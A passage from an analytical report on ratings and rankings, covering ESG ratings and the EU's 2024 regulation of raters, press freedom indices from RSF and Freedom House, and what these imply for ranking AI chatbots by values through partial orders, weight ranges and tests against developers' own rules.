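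Some of this could happen without ratings. After an unusually dirty or clean year, a company will probably move back toward its usual level of pollution. Researchers can separate this from the effect of a rating only by comparing rated companies with unrated ones that started from a similar position.

The emissions studies are valuable because they measure what companies did, independently of the rater. A better ESG score is much weaker evidence that a company behaved better. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel compared KLD's environmental ratings with companies' later records in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* Companies with more "concerns" later polluted slightly more and breached regulations more often. "Strengths" did not accurately predict either outcome, so a company that gained strengths had not necessarily become cleaner.

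Companies can also raise some scores just by reporting more. Berg and colleagues learned from S&P Global that some raters never give a company a good score on an indicator if it left the matching question blank, however good its record. They also warn that executives may work towards one rating and neglect other ESG issues, as the multitask model predicts.

### Why Tesla left the index and ExxonMobil stayed

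In May 2022, S&P Dow Jones Indices dropped Tesla from its S&P 500 ESG Index but kept ExxonMobil (Fortune, 2022). This made it look as though an oil company had performed better on the environment than an electric car maker.

But the index compared companies with others in their own industry. Tesla's score was in the bottom quarter of its global industry group, according to Fox Business' *Tesla removed from S&P 500's ESG index; Musk responds*. ExxonMobil was also compared with its own industry, so its place in the index did not mean that it was greener than Tesla. *Why S&P Booted Tesla from its ESG index* (Semenova, 2022) reports that Tesla's score was "fairly stable" but had fallen behind those of its peers.

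The score also covered more than carbon emissions. NDTV's *Tesla Removed From S&P 500 ESG Index* (2022) lists claims of racial discrimination, crashes linked to Tesla's Autopilot system, and a lack of published details about its low-carbon strategy and codes of conduct. Tesla could have addressed the last problem by publishing documents, without changing its cars or factories.

Elon Musk called ESG "a scam" and said its criteria measured compliance with "the leftist agenda". He has attacked the ADL in a similar way.

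### Who pays, and who can rewrite the past

Berg and colleagues say that investors pay for ESG ratings, whereas companies pay for their own credit ratings. This removes one conflict of interest, because a company cannot shop around for a generous rater. But some ESG raters charge the companies they rate, and others belong to groups that sell other products. In 2019, Moody's bought the ESG rater Vigeo-Eiris and S&P Global bought RobecoSAM. Both also sell credit ratings, so they may hesitate to offend a company that pays for one.

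A 2021 study for the European Commission reported conflicts of interest in the ESG ratings industry. This does not establish how much those conflicts distort scores. Berg and colleagues leave the question of whether ESG raters have an incentive to adjust their ratings to future research.

Raters can also revise old scores, which makes their track record hard to judge. Suppose a rater gives a company 70, a scandal follows, and the rater then lowers the old score to 50 in its database. Anyone who later studied the database would wrongly conclude that the rating had predicted the scandal. Revisions can have good reasons, such as a corrected error or a better method, but outsiders need the original score to judge whether a revision was justified.

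### The European Union's rules for raters

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), which has applied since 2 July 2026, addresses many of these problems without prescribing what a good company is. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) authorises raters, supervises them directly and can fine them. Most existing raters had until 2 November to apply, according to Linklaters' *EU ESG Ratings Regulation resources*, and may keep operating while they wait for a decision.

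Under the regulation, a rater must:

- state whether a rating measures risk to the company, the company's impact on the world, or both, and in what proportion
- publish separate environmental, social and governance ratings, or disclose the weight of each in a combined one
- say whether a rating is absolute or relative
- explain its data sources, its estimates and its policy for revising historical data
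- give the reasons when a change of method or data raises or lowers a rating
- disclose its main conflicts of interest.

A rater cannot sell consulting, auditing or credit ratings from the same legal entity, although another firm in its group can. Before first rating a company, the rater must give it at least two full working days' notice so it can point out factual errors. The company has no right to influence the method or the result.

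The regulation lets raters choose their own methods, on the grounds that users have different needs and diversity promotes competition. Another reason not to standardise ratings, according to Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023), is that a single official rating would "set in stone an imperfect measure", which companies could manipulate and nobody would have an incentive to improve.

These disclosures should prevent some misunderstandings. An investor who knows that a rating is relative to a company's industry will not read it as a comparison between Tesla and ExxonMobil. The disclosures are less likely to make raters agree. Weights are among the easiest things to disclose, but they accounted for only 6% of the disagreement in 2014. Measurement accounted for much more, and raters can withhold trade secrets about how they measure. But they must list the topics they cover and say whether these match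 the topics in EU reporting standards, which is a step towards the common categories that Berg and colleagues recommend.

It is too early to judge the results. A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on transparency and integrity of ESG rating activities* (2026) reports that the detailed disclosure rules appeared only on 28 July 2026. The European Commission has until January 2029 to evaluate the law. The United Kingdom is following more slowly. Professional Adviser's *FCA brings ESG ratings providers under scope for first time* (2026) reports that raters there will need authorisation from 29 June 2028.

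### From companies to chatbots

The confusion between risk and impact could easily arise with AI models. A bank may prefer a customer chatbot that refuses to discuss politics, because it is unlikely to embarrass the bank, but a voter who wants to understand an election would find the same chatbot useless. A ranker should therefore say whether a high score means low risk for the business that uses the model or good effects on the people who talk to it.

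The finding that weights hardly matter in ESG ratings does not apply to rankings of AI models by their values. ESG raters' overall scores were all positively correlated with one another, whereas the ADL and The Future of Free Speech ranked the same chatbots in nearly opposite orders. A modest change of weight in a composite of those two scores is enough to alter which chatbot ranks first.

Organizations that rank AI models can investigate their disagreements much more easily than ESG raters can. The ADL and The Future of Free Speech could give both sets of prompts to the same versions of the models and score every answer under both sets of rules. If the ranking depended mainly on the prompts, the disagreement would be about scope, and if it depended mainly on the rules, it would be about what counts as a good answer. They could also prevent a version of the rater effect by hiding each model's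 name from the judge and having it score each answer separately, whereas an ESG analyst can hardly assess a company without knowing which one it is.

Christensen and colleagues' result suggests that if developers published far more about their models, rankers with different standards might find more to disagree about.

The biggest difference between rating companies and ranking AI models is speed. A ranker can retest a model in hours, and a developer can change the model's behaviour with a new system prompt, as xAI did with grok-4-fast. A company may need years to replace a polluting factory. If developers behave like the companies in Chatterji and Toffel's study, which improved most where it cost little, they should respond to rankings more readily than manufacturers do, but they will tend to choose the easiest changes. Because models can change so quickly, a score can also go out of date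 within days.

Researchers who study AI rankings also lack an equivalent of the government's pollution figures. They can repeat a ranker's prompts or write new ones, but most users' conversations with chatbots are private, and developers hold the records. To find out whether users got different answers once a model's score improved, researchers would need samples of those conversations from before and after the ranking, collected with users' consent and stripped of personal details.

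The EU's approach would need changes before it could work for AI value rankings. The regulation covers only ESG ratings, and it exempts non-profits that publish ratings free of charge for non-commercial purposes, though it encourages them to follow the transparency rules where they can. A law for AI rankers with the same exemption would probably not cover the ADL, The Future of Free Speech or SpeechMap. They could still voluntarily disclose the most useful information, starting with what a high score means and how they handle old results when their method changes.

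## What press freedom indices show

Organisations that rank countries by press freedom have long said what their scores measure, as the EU's new rules require ESG raters to do. They also openly want more press freedom. They resemble the ADL or SpeechMap more than an ESG agency in this respect, but they have been publishing rankings for much longer.

The best-known ranking is the World Press Freedom Index, which now covers 180 countries and territories. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a Paris-based organisation that defends journalists, has published it since 2002. The *2026 RSF Index* ranks Norway first for the tenth year in a row and Eritrea last. The United States fell seven places to 64th, and India is 157th.

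### How RSF and Freedom House score a country

RSF defines press freedom as journalists' ability to choose, produce and spread news in the public interest, free from interference and from threats to their safety. The Communication Initiative's *World Press Freedom Index* describes the method RSF has used since 2022. RSF counts abuses against journalists and news outlets, and sends a questionnaire to journalists, researchers and human rights defenders. It uses both to score each country on five indicators: politics, law, economics, society and culture, and safety. Each indicator runs from 0 to 100, where 100 is best, and the country's overall score is the unweighted average of the five.

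In the Reporters Without Borders (RSF) press freedom index, a country can offset a ten-point fall in its safety indicator, which covers journalists' safety, with a ten-point rise in its economic indicator. RSF also sorts overall scores into named bands: "good" (above 85), "satisfactory" (70 to 85), "problematic" (55 to 70), "difficult" (40 to 55) and "very serious" (below 40).

Freedom House, an American organisation founded in 1941 to promote democracy, measures political rights and civil liberties more broadly. Its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) covers 195 countries and 13 territories. Analysts award 0 to 4 points on each of 25 questions, 10 on political rights and 15 on civil liberties. The two totals, out of 40 and 60, count equally towards a status of Free, Partly Free or Not Free. A point of political rights therefore affects a country's status roughly one and a half times as much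 as a point of civil liberties, although the two count the same in the total out of 100.

Only one of the 25 questions is specifically about free and independent media. Freedom House also published a separate press index until 2017. It had 23 questions, and its scale ran from 0 (best) to 100 (worst), the reverse of RSF's.

The two organisations can move the same country in opposite directions. After the army seized power in Madagascar in 2025, Freedom House's *Madagascar* lowered the country's score from 55 to 50, while RSF raised its rank from 113th to 103rd. Both could be right, because a coup ends elected government at once but may take longer to change journalists' working conditions. RSF found little improvement in those conditions, raising Madagascar's score by only 0.15 points. The country climbed mainly because 13 others fell below it.

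### A higher rank with a lower score

The Philippines rose from 116th in press freedom in 2025 to 114th in 2026, even though its score fell from 49.57 to 46.79. MEXC's *Why a higher global index rank means less freedom* (2026), a repost of an article from the Philippine news site Rappler, attributes the lower score mainly to security and economics.

The five indicators count equally toward a country's overall score. The Inquirer lists the 2025 scores as 39.62 for politics, 39.58 for economics, 52.4 for law, 54.69 for society and 61.57 for security, which average 49.57. In 2026 the security score fell by 7.54 points to 54.03, which lowered the average by 1.51 points. The economic score fell by 5.08 points to 34.5, which lowered it by another 1.02. Together, these two declines account for 2.52 of the 2.78 points that the country lost.

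The Philippines still rose in the ranking because other countries lost more points. In RSF's lists for the two years, seven countries dropped from above the Philippines to below it: Israel, Tanzania, South Sudan, Niger, Zimbabwe, Ecuador and Georgia. Five others overtook it, so it gained two places overall.

Ranks are especially unreliable in the middle of the list, where countries have similar scores. In 2026, six points separated 100th place from 120th, so a one-point change could move a country about three places. Norway, which ranked first, could have lost 3.7 points without changing rank.

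### What the 2022 method did to the record

Reporters Without Borders (RSF) overhauled its method in 2022, introducing the five indicators and a longer questionnaire with 123 questions. *RSF's 2022 World Press Freedom Index* (2022) warned that "care should be taken" in comparing the results with those of 2021. Press Gazette (2022) repeated the warning but still compared the two years "to give some context".

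Wikipedia's *World Press Freedom Index* lists the scores for eight editions, which show how large the break was. For each edition, the table gives the score of the country in 90th place, the middle of the list, and the number of countries that would fall into the two worst bands under today's cut-off of 55.

| Edition | Score in 90th place | Countries below 55, of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 68.82 | 42 |
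| 2020 | 69.06 | 40 |
| 2021 | 68.33 | 44 |
| 2022 (new method) | 59.17 | 70 |
| 2023 | 59.25 | 73 |
| 2024 | 56.72 | 85 |
| 2025 | 55.20 | 90 |
| 2026 | 54.29 | 94 |

The number of countries scoring below 55 rose by 26 in 2022, when RSF introduced a new method, and by 24 over the next four years. In 2026, RSF announced that 52.2% of countries were in the two worst bands, compared with 13.7% in 2002, without mentioning the change in method. The rise since 2022 is good evidence of a decline in press freedom by RSF's standard, because the basic method has stayed the same. The comparison with 2002 probably exaggerates the decline, but the published scores don't show by how much.

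Some of the jump in 2022 must reflect real events. Hong Kong fell from 80th to 148th that year, and its score dropped from 69.56 to 41.64. The pro-democracy newspaper Apple Daily had closed in 2021 after police arrested its executives and the authorities froze its assets. But China had imposed its national security law on the city in June 2020, and the edition covering 2020 lowered Hong Kong's score by less than half a point. Perhaps the old method was slow to register repression, or perhaps most of the damage to the press came in 2021.

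The Netherlands fell from sixth to 28th in the same edition. Reporters Without Borders' *RSF 2022 Index Europe* (2022) discusses this alongside the murder of the Dutch crime reporter Peter R. de Vries. The country returned to sixth a year later under the same new method, which suggests that the murder affected its rank more than the method did. Timor-Leste rose from 71st to 17th and stayed in the top 20 for two more years, which looks more like an effect of the new method.

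RSF could have separated the effect of events from the effect of its new method by scoring one year with both the old and new methods. If Hong Kong had scored 60 for 2021 under the old method and 42 under the new one, readers would have known that about 10 points of its fall came from events and 18 from the change of method.

### How far the indices agree

Press freedom raters agree with one another much more than ESG raters do. Lee Becker, Tudor Vlad and Nancy Nusser compared measures by Freedom House, RSF, the Committee to Protect Journalists and IREX, an American non-profit that rated how sustainable countries' media were. Their abstract, quoted in Annenberg Library's *Media freedom assessment and evaluation* (2007), reports considerable consistency. Vlad and Becker later correlated the Freedom House, RSF and IREX measures. According to J-Source, they reasoned that markedly different results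 would suggest bias or randomness. The European Journalism Observatory reports that they found high reliability.

A correlation between indices is good evidence that their scores aren't random but weaker evidence that they are unbiased, because raters can agree while sharing the same error. Suppose two raters both give 20 extra points to any country where private companies own most of the media. A country with strong, independent public broadcasters would look less free in both indices, and the shared mistake would make the raters agree more closely.

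Press freedom raters may well share some assumptions. Becker and Vlad point out in *What We Have Learned Recently About Country-Level Measures of Media Freedom* that the Freedom House and RSF measures both come from media advocacy. Agreement between the two measures shows that the raters apply a similar concept of press freedom consistently, but it gives people who reject that concept no reason to accept the ratings.

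A better check is to ask people outside that world. Becker and Vlad compared the ratings with opinion surveys and found that citizens of countries rated highly by both organisations also believed their press was free, according to the Cox Center's *Cox Research Team Finds Media Freedom Indicators Linked to Public Opinion*. People in repressive countries may be afraid to criticise their press in a survey, but that fear would make them sound more satisfied and so weaken the link with the ratings, which makes the observed link harder to dismiss. Citizens and experts could still have learned the same idea of a free press from the same sources.

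### Do the scores favour the West?

Critics of Freedom House object both to its idea of freedom and to how it has applied that idea. The political scientist Diego Giannone argued in 2010 that the survey's checklist had come to reflect a neoliberal view, which gives great weight to private property and free enterprise and little to economic equality. More accurate scoring would not resolve this disagreement, because a social democrat and a libertarian could agree on every fact about a country and still disagree about how free it is.

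The charge that Freedom House favours friends of the United States is easier to test. In 2016 Nils Steiner compared its scores with other democracy indices and checked whether the differences were related to countries' ties with the United States. Steiner found strong and consistent evidence that, before 1988, countries with closer ties received better scores than the other indices would predict. The evidence for later years was weaker but still suggested a possible bias.

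One explanation for the improvement is a change in who produced the ratings. Raymond Gastil, a specialist in regional studies, designed them in 1972 and produced them until a larger team took over in 1989 (Freedom House, 2026). But the Cold War ended at about the same time, so the improvement may owe as much to politics as to procedure. Freedom House has defended its ratings as independent and based on evidence, but some critics doubt this because it has long relied on US government grants.

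The other indices in Steiner's comparison may have biases of their own, so a gap between two indices does not show which one is biased. In 2000 Kenneth Bollen and Pamela Paxton examined several sets of democracy ratings from the 1970s and 1980s and found that Gastil's ratings tended to be too harsh on Marxist-Leninist countries and too generous to mainly Christian ones, while a rival set erred in the opposite direction.

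RSF's results do not look especially pro-American. *Rangliste der Pressefreiheit 2026* (Reporter ohne Grenzen, 2026), the full list from RSF's German section, ranks the United States below Ghana, Botswana and Mauritania. Israel and Saudi Arabia, two of the closest US partners in the Middle East, are 116th and 176th. A bias towards Europe is harder to rule out. European countries occupy the first 19 places, followed by Canada in 20th and South Africa in 21st. An index biased towards Europe would produce this pattern, but so would an accurate one if Europe's press is freer.

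*The RSF ranking and the blind spots of the non-Western world* (2026), from the French magazine Conflits, argues that a credible ranking would need more local indicators. It accepts that the index is useful for raising the alarm, but warns that without them the index could become a way of "morally ranking the world".

RSF already relies on many local respondents, but they assess the country they live in, so a Norwegian and an Indian may apply different standards. A Norwegian might call a minister's rude remark serious political pressure, while an Indian who knows reporters in prison might not mention it. That would make the press look less free in Norway and freer in India than it is.

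V-Dem, a research project based in Sweden that measures democracy, addresses this problem by asking experts from different countries to rate the same short descriptions of imaginary countries. If the Norwegian consistently rates these descriptions lower than the Indian does, V-Dem's statistical model can adjust for the difference.

### What governments do with their rank

Philippine officials have treated the index differently depending on its result. When the country slipped two places to 138th in 2021, the president's spokesman, Harry Roque, said the fall "doesn't mean much", according to BusinessWorld's *Palace downplays Manila's latest decline in World Press Freedom*. In 2022 it fell to 147th, with a score less than two points above the cut-off for the index's worst category. The communications secretary pointed out that the country was still outside that category, as Manila Bulletin's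 *PH falls to No. 147 in global press freedom index* (2022) reports.

The country then climbed 18 places in 2025, under a new president. RSF attributed the rise mainly to improved safety for journalists. The Presidential Communications Office's *President Marcos hails PH rise in 2025 Press Freedom Index* (2025) quotes an official who called the rise good news and said the president was delighted.

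After the two-place rise in 2026, the Philippine government's task force on media security spoke of "progress". Its statement, as quoted in The Manila Times' *PH world press freedom ranking improves* (2026), did not mention the lower score. The task force also called 114th the country's highest rank in 21 years, a comparison that ignores the change of method. In its analysis, RSF describes the task force as unable to stop the cycle of violence against journalists.

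A rank can still help people who want reform. The Philippine budget secretary used the 2025 result to call for a freedom of information law, according to the Department of Budget and Management's *Pangandaman Calls for Passage of FOI Bill* (2025). Kelley and Simmons describe similar domestic pressure, but in this case it came from inside the government and followed a good result.

India's information ministry set up a unit in 2020 to monitor the country's rank in the index. Ministers have since told parliament that they reject RSF's conclusions, partly because they consider its sample too small and its method opaque. A handful of respondents could easily misjudge a country of more than 1.4 billion people. But India's score fell from 41 in 2022 to about 32 in 2026 under a single method, and small samples alone would more likely make scores fluctuate than fall so far.

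Some scores affect a country's funding as well as its reputation. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US government aid agency, has used Freedom House's scores and RSF's index to help decide which poorer countries qualify for its grants. A government that wants a grant has a reason to improve its score even if it does not care what RSF thinks.

There is little evidence that the indices have made the press freer. In 2007, when several democracies improved, Reporters Without Borders said its repeated appeals to them had perhaps "finally borne fruit". One of them was Japan, which rose 14 places after militant nationalists attacked the press less often, but a ranking of countries seems unlikely to have restrained those nationalists.

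The fall in scores since 2022 does not prove that the index has failed, because press freedom might have declined further without it. Kelley and Simmons could compare graded countries with ungraded ones, but RSF ranks nearly every country, so researchers studying its index have almost no comparison group. They would also need a measure of press freedom independent of the index, such as the number of journalists in prison.

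### Lessons for ranking AI models

Press freedom scores already influence tests of AI models. When the Oversight Board studied whether models refuse to criticise repressive governments, it chose five restrictive places that Freedom House rated "not free" both in general and online. The five permissive places were all rated "free". The Board also used Freedom House's scores for free expression as a proxy for whether a country enforces its laws against criticism. If Freedom House were biased, some of that bias could have passed into the Board's study.

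The choice of index seems to matter little here. The Board also looked at each place's laws and at United Nations reports on how it enforces them. RSF's 2026 scores would produce the same two groups. The lowest score in the permissive group is Chile's 60.84, and the highest in the restrictive group is Thailand's 53.97. The choice of index would matter much more in a study that included countries with scores between those two.

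The Philippine example shows why a ranker of AI models should publish scores as prominently as ranks. Otherwise a developer could release a worse model and still advertise a rise of two places if its competitors' models had declined more.

Rankers of models can handle a change of method much better than RSF did. RSF cannot easily ask its experts to answer a new questionnaire about conditions several years ago, but a ranker can save every answer the models give and rescore them all under new rules, as SpeechMap did when it changed its judge. Adding prompts is harder, because nobody can test them on models that developers have withdrawn. A ranker who expects to add prompts should therefore keep some old ones unchanged in every edition, so that readers can follow at least part of the score over time.

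Rankers of AI models could also adapt V-Dem's use of imaginary countries. If a ranker uses American judges for English answers and Polish judges for Polish ones, both groups could first score the same set of translated replies. The ranker could then tell whether a model behaves differently in Polish or the Polish judges are just stricter.

Agreement between AI model rankings calls for the same caution as agreement between Freedom House and RSF. SpeechMap and The Future of Free Speech ranked models similarly, but both started from the view that openness is good, so their agreement gives the ADL no reason to accept that a chatbot should write whatever its users request.

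Most of the countries ranked by press freedom indices have joined a treaty that protects free expression, so campaigners can accuse a low-ranked government of breaking its own commitments. Rankers of AI models lack this advantage because developers have made no comparable promise to follow the ADL's or SpeechMap's standard. But many developers have published policies on how their models should behave, and a ranker could test each model against its developer's policy. The developer would then find it hard to dismiss a poor result as someone else's politics, although a developer with vague or undemanding policies could easily do well.

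## What could be published instead of a single order

Instead of putting every model in one list, a ranker can publish how each model does against its developer's own policy. It can also publish separate scores that readers weight themselves, an order that leaves some pairs of models unranked, or a range of ranks for each model. Many people who favour these other options are *pluralists*, who believe that there are several basic values, that these values conflict, and that no common scale settles every conflict.

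### Why some pairs might stay unranked

Free expression and protection from hatred both matter, and a chatbot can do better on one by doing worse on the other. Two people can agree about everything Claude and Grok wrote in tests by the ADL and The Future of Free Speech, yet prefer different chatbots because they weigh the two values differently. Pluralists hold that neither person has to be mistaken. Publishing a single ordering means choosing one set of weights and presenting the result as a fact about the models.

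In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen imagines three children quarrelling over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is too poor to own any other toys, and Carla made it. Each claim rests on a serious principle, and Sen doubts that impartial people must all choose the same child. He still thinks some claims can be ranked. A fourth child who could not play, had plenty of toys and did not make the flute would have a weaker claim than the others on all three principles. We can rank options where the reasonable principles agree and leave the rest unranked, which gives a *partial order*.

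The philosopher Ruth Chang has an argument against recording the unranked pairs as ties. Suppose you think that neither Claude nor Grok is better overall. If they were exactly equal, one extra ADL point for Grok would make Grok better. But you would probably still be unable to say which is better, so they were not equal. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that they can be compared even though neither is better and they are not equal. The philosopher John Broome argues instead that it is vague which one is better. On either view, a list that ranks one above the other, or declares a tie, is more precise than the values behind it.

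A partial order may not identify a single best model, but a school still has to buy a chatbot. Sen argues that a sensible chooser needs only an option that no other option beats, and there may be several. This is good advice if the partial order rules out most of the options, but poor advice if it rules out hardly any.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of pluralistic test for language models. The first reports a model's results on several objectives separately. The second tests whether a user can steer the model towards different trade-offs between those objectives. In the third, judges with different values score the answers, and an explicit rule combines their scores. Steering would suit someone who wants blunt answers at work and cautious ones for their children. But it leaves the choice of values to the user, and the ADL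 would not want an extremist to have that choice.

### Dominance among six chatbots

The simplest partial order uses *dominance*. One model dominates another if it scores at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one. Nobody has to choose weights, because any weighted average that gives every dimension a positive weight would rank the dominant model above the other.

Six chatbots have scores from both the ADL and The Future of Free Speech, and they form 15 pairs. Dominance ranks only one of these pairs, placing ChatGPT above DeepSeek because ChatGPT accepted as many prompts and has a higher ADL score. In the other 14 pairs, the chatbot with the higher ADL score accepted fewer prompts.

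Even that one result is fragile. If DeepSeek had accepted one more prompt, dominance would have produced no ranking, and it produces none on the Facebook posts alone, where DeepSeek accepted more than ChatGPT. Treating one-point gaps as ties would instead put Gemini above DeepSeek as well, because Gemini accepted far more prompts and trails DeepSeek by one ADL point.

If the two scores were unrelated and had no ties, we would expect dominance to rank half the pairs. In general, with *d* unrelated dimensions, the chance that one of two models dominates the other is

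2 × (1/2)^*d* = 1/2^(*d* − 1),

which falls to one in 1,024 for 11 dimensions. Real dimensions are often related, though, as a ranking of countries shows. The Better Life Index, an online tool from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, scored its 34 members on 11 topics such as income, housing and health. Kasparian and Rolland (2012), in *OECD’s “Better life index*, tested what happens when the weights on these topics change. In 262 of the 528 pairs they counted (34 countries would actually make 561), no choice of weights reversed the order. The countries that do well on one topic tend to do well on others, so dominance ranks about half the pairs instead of almost none.

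Dominance is therefore less informative the more the dimensions conflict, and those conflicts are what people argue about in value rankings. It also treats a higher score as better on every dimension, so it doesn't account for models that are too open or too cautious.

Developers could also exploit a partial order, because adding a dimension can make a ranked pair unranked, though it can never reverse the pair's order. For example, anyone can download DeepSeek's model, while the ChatGPT model in these tests is closed. If the ranker added openness as a third dimension, ChatGPT would no longer dominate DeepSeek, and the partial order would not rank any pair.

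### Best and worst places

A ranker can give more information by publishing the range of ranks each model could hold. The ranker finds this range by taking a weighted average of each model's two scores and varying the weight on the ADL score from 0 to 1.

| Chatbot | Best place | Worst place |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1 | 4 |
| Claude | 1 | 6 |
| Grok | 1 | 6 |
| ChatGPT | 2 | 5 |
| Llama | 2 | 5 |
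| DeepSeek | 3 | 6 |

Claude and Grok can each finish first or last depending on the weights, so naming a winner requires choosing weights. Gemini never falls below fourth, which might appeal to a buyer with no firm view about the weights. Normalising the scores differently would not change these ranges, because rescaling a score has the same effect as changing its weight, and the table already covers every weight.

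The ranges narrow if the ranker rules out extreme weights. With weights between 0.4 and 0.6, Claude is always first, Gemini and ChatGPT take second and third in either order, and the other three take the remaining places. The ranker then has to defend those limits, and normalisation matters again. But a range is easier to defend than a single number, and readers who reject it can go back to the full table.

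No weight puts DeepSeek above ChatGPT, but their ranges overlap, which makes it look as though either could come out ahead. A ranker should therefore publish the pairs in which one model dominates the other, along with the ranges.

The best possible place in a ranking can also be misleading. Kasparian and Rolland found that 16 of the 34 countries in the Better Life Index could come first under some set of weights. But when they drew more than 430 million sets of weights at random, Canada, Australia or Sweden came first in 96% of them. Japan could come first only with finely tuned weights. When they allowed only whole-number weights from 0 to 5, as the website did at the time, Japan's best place was 12th.

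Publishing the share of possible weights that put each model first would expose such cases. On the raw scores, Claude leads whenever the ADL score has a weight above 0.37, which is 63% of the possible weights. That share is not the probability that Claude is the best model, because people don't pick their values at random and rescaling the scores would change the figure.

### Microsoft's Value Compass

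A ranker can also publish a profile of each model and let readers set the weights themselves. The most developed example for AI is Value Compass, a website led by Microsoft Research Asia. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) argues that values are plural and often impossible to measure on one scale, so a single score gives users little information.

The site profiled 33 models on 27 dimensions from four systems:

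- ten basic human values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as benevolence, tradition and power
- five moral foundations (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity)
- six qualities that researchers derived from language models themselves, such as usefulness to the user
- six areas of safety, such as misinformation

Most tests of values ask a model to choose an answer or fill in a questionnaire. Yao and colleagues object that this measures a model's knowledge of values rather than whether its behavior reflects them. On the moral foundations, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 scored very high on such tests but much lower when they had to write open answers. Value Compass therefore uses open answers. A large language model picks out the ideas in each answer, such as encouraging people to succeed, and a smaller model trained for the task matches those ideas to values, such as achievement.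 The tested model's score for a value is its average over many questions and answers.

The questions come from another program, which writes new ones as models change. It looks for questions that maximise

(1 − α) × (how much the models' values differ) + α × (how strongly the answers express values),

where α sets the balance between the two aims. One such question compared learning through experience with traditional teaching. OpenAI's o3-mini recommended experience because it encourages creativity, while DeepSeek-R1 preferred structured lessons. In *Value Compass Leaderboard*, a talk about the project, Xiaoyuan Yi explains that DeepSeek's reasoning was practical: exams are still traditional, so pupils who neglect memorisation will lose out. The program that reads the answers counts this as a preference for conformity, but it could equally be sensible advice to someone with an exam to pass.

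Searching for questions that divide the models makes their profiles easier to tell apart, but it exaggerates the differences a typical user would see. With a fixed set of questions, four very different models received nearly the same scores. Yao and colleagues took this as a fault in the questions, but the models could really be similar, as other research has found.

Users can choose which dimensions count, how much weight each one gets, and how to combine them, for instance by taking a model's lowest score or multiplying its scores together. Until users change these settings, the main page ranks models by a single score, the average of all the dimensions in the chosen system, even though the project objects to single scores.

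The default makes some sense for safety, where a higher score is at least meant to be better, but much less for Schwartz's ten values. He designed the theory to describe what people care about, and some of the values conflict. A model with 90 for power and 30 for benevolence gets the same average from those two as a model with the scores reversed. A low average may also just mean that a model keeps values out of its answers. In its summary of the results, Value Compass suggests this as one reason some models have flatter profiles and lower overall scores. Someone who wants a neutral chatbot would rank those models near the top.

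The safety scores contain judgements as well. They count adult content as harmful, which Value Compass admits may be wrong for sex education. Most advanced models scored above 90 on many of the safety dimensions, so they are hard to tell apart there. On the harder moral foundations test, the best score was 68.36, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. (Like the other models named here, it is now obsolete.)

Yao and colleagues had 15 people try the site, 11 of them AI researchers, and their answers gave it a high usability score of 81.5 out of 100. But they first completed set tasks that taught them what the site could do. The study does not show whether an ordinary visitor would change the default weights.

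### Minimum standards

A ranker can also set a minimum score for each dimension and report which models meet every minimum. This commits the ranker to the view that some failures are too serious for strengths elsewhere to offset. Models get no extra credit for scoring above a minimum, so developers have less incentive to push a dimension too far.

The result depends heavily on where the minimums are set. If a ranker requires an ADL score of at least 50 and an acceptance rate of at least 75%, only ChatGPT and DeepSeek pass. Lowering the first minimum to 49 lets in Gemini, and lowering the second to 73% lets in Claude. A single ADL point is hardly the difference between an acceptable chatbot and an unacceptable one. The ranker could publish how far each model is above or below each minimum, but readers could then use those margins to rank the models again.

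Minimum standards work best when people with different values would draw the line in roughly the same place. Most would probably agree that a model should criticise a repressive government as readily as a democratic one, and a ranker could test for that and report pass or fail. They would not agree on how often a model must write one-sided Facebook posts to pass.

### Distance from named populations

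Value Compass also publishes the correlation between each model's scores on Schwartz's ten values and the average scores of people in several countries, taken from large international surveys. Most models were closest to France, the United Kingdom and the United States, followed by China. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-Max, were not significantly closer to Chinese values than the other models were.

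If a ranker publishes several distances together, no population is the standard for all the others. A French user and a Chinese user can sort the same table differently, and both can be right. The ranker then makes no claim that a model's values are good.

Correlating a model's scores with a country's average ratings also misses some differences. If people in a country rate security, benevolence and power at 6, 5 and 2, and a model scores 5, 4 and 1, the correlation is perfect although the model scores lower on all three. Averages also conceal disagreement within a country. If half the population rates tradition at 1 and the other half at 5, a model that scores 3 matches the average but not anyone's actual rating. A ranker could include groups within countries, such as religious and non-religious people, but would need good survey data for each. Yao and colleagues say such data are scarce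 even for many national cultures.

### Holding developers to their own rules

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others publish rules for their models, and evaluators can test each model against its own developer's rules. Such a test commits evaluators to little more than the view that developers should keep their word.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models from six developers in this way. The researchers split the published rules into more than 100 statements, generated prompts to test each one, and had language models judge the answers. As a minimum standard of consistency, they required a developer's model to follow the developer's rules according to the developer's own judge model. They still found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

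A model may fail because its developer's rules are contradictory or incomplete. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues gave 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI scenarios in which two legitimate principles conflicted. The models' responses differed significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios, and large differences tended to reveal contradictions or gaps in the published rules. If a developer tells its model both to respect the user's wishes and to prevent harm, without saying which comes first, the model will sometimes have to break one rule to follow the other.

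The main weakness of this kind of test is that it rewards consistency even when the rules are bad. A developer could forbid its model to criticise any government, and a model that always obeyed would get full marks. A developer could also improve its score by deleting the rules its model breaks. xAI had no hate speech policy when The Future of Free Speech examined it, so Grok could not have lost marks on such a test for breaking one.

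Scores for how well a model follows its developer's own rules are a poor basis for comparing developers. A model that follows 80% of a strict, detailed rulebook may behave better than one that follows 98% of a short, vague one. A ranker should publish the rules next to the results so that readers can judge both. It could also record every change to the rules between tests, so that readers can see when a developer improved its score by promising less.

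### A university ranking without a winner

All these alternatives give up the simple message that makes people notice a ranking. Two large public projects have tried for years to do without that message, and their history suggests what readers would do with similar results for chatbots.

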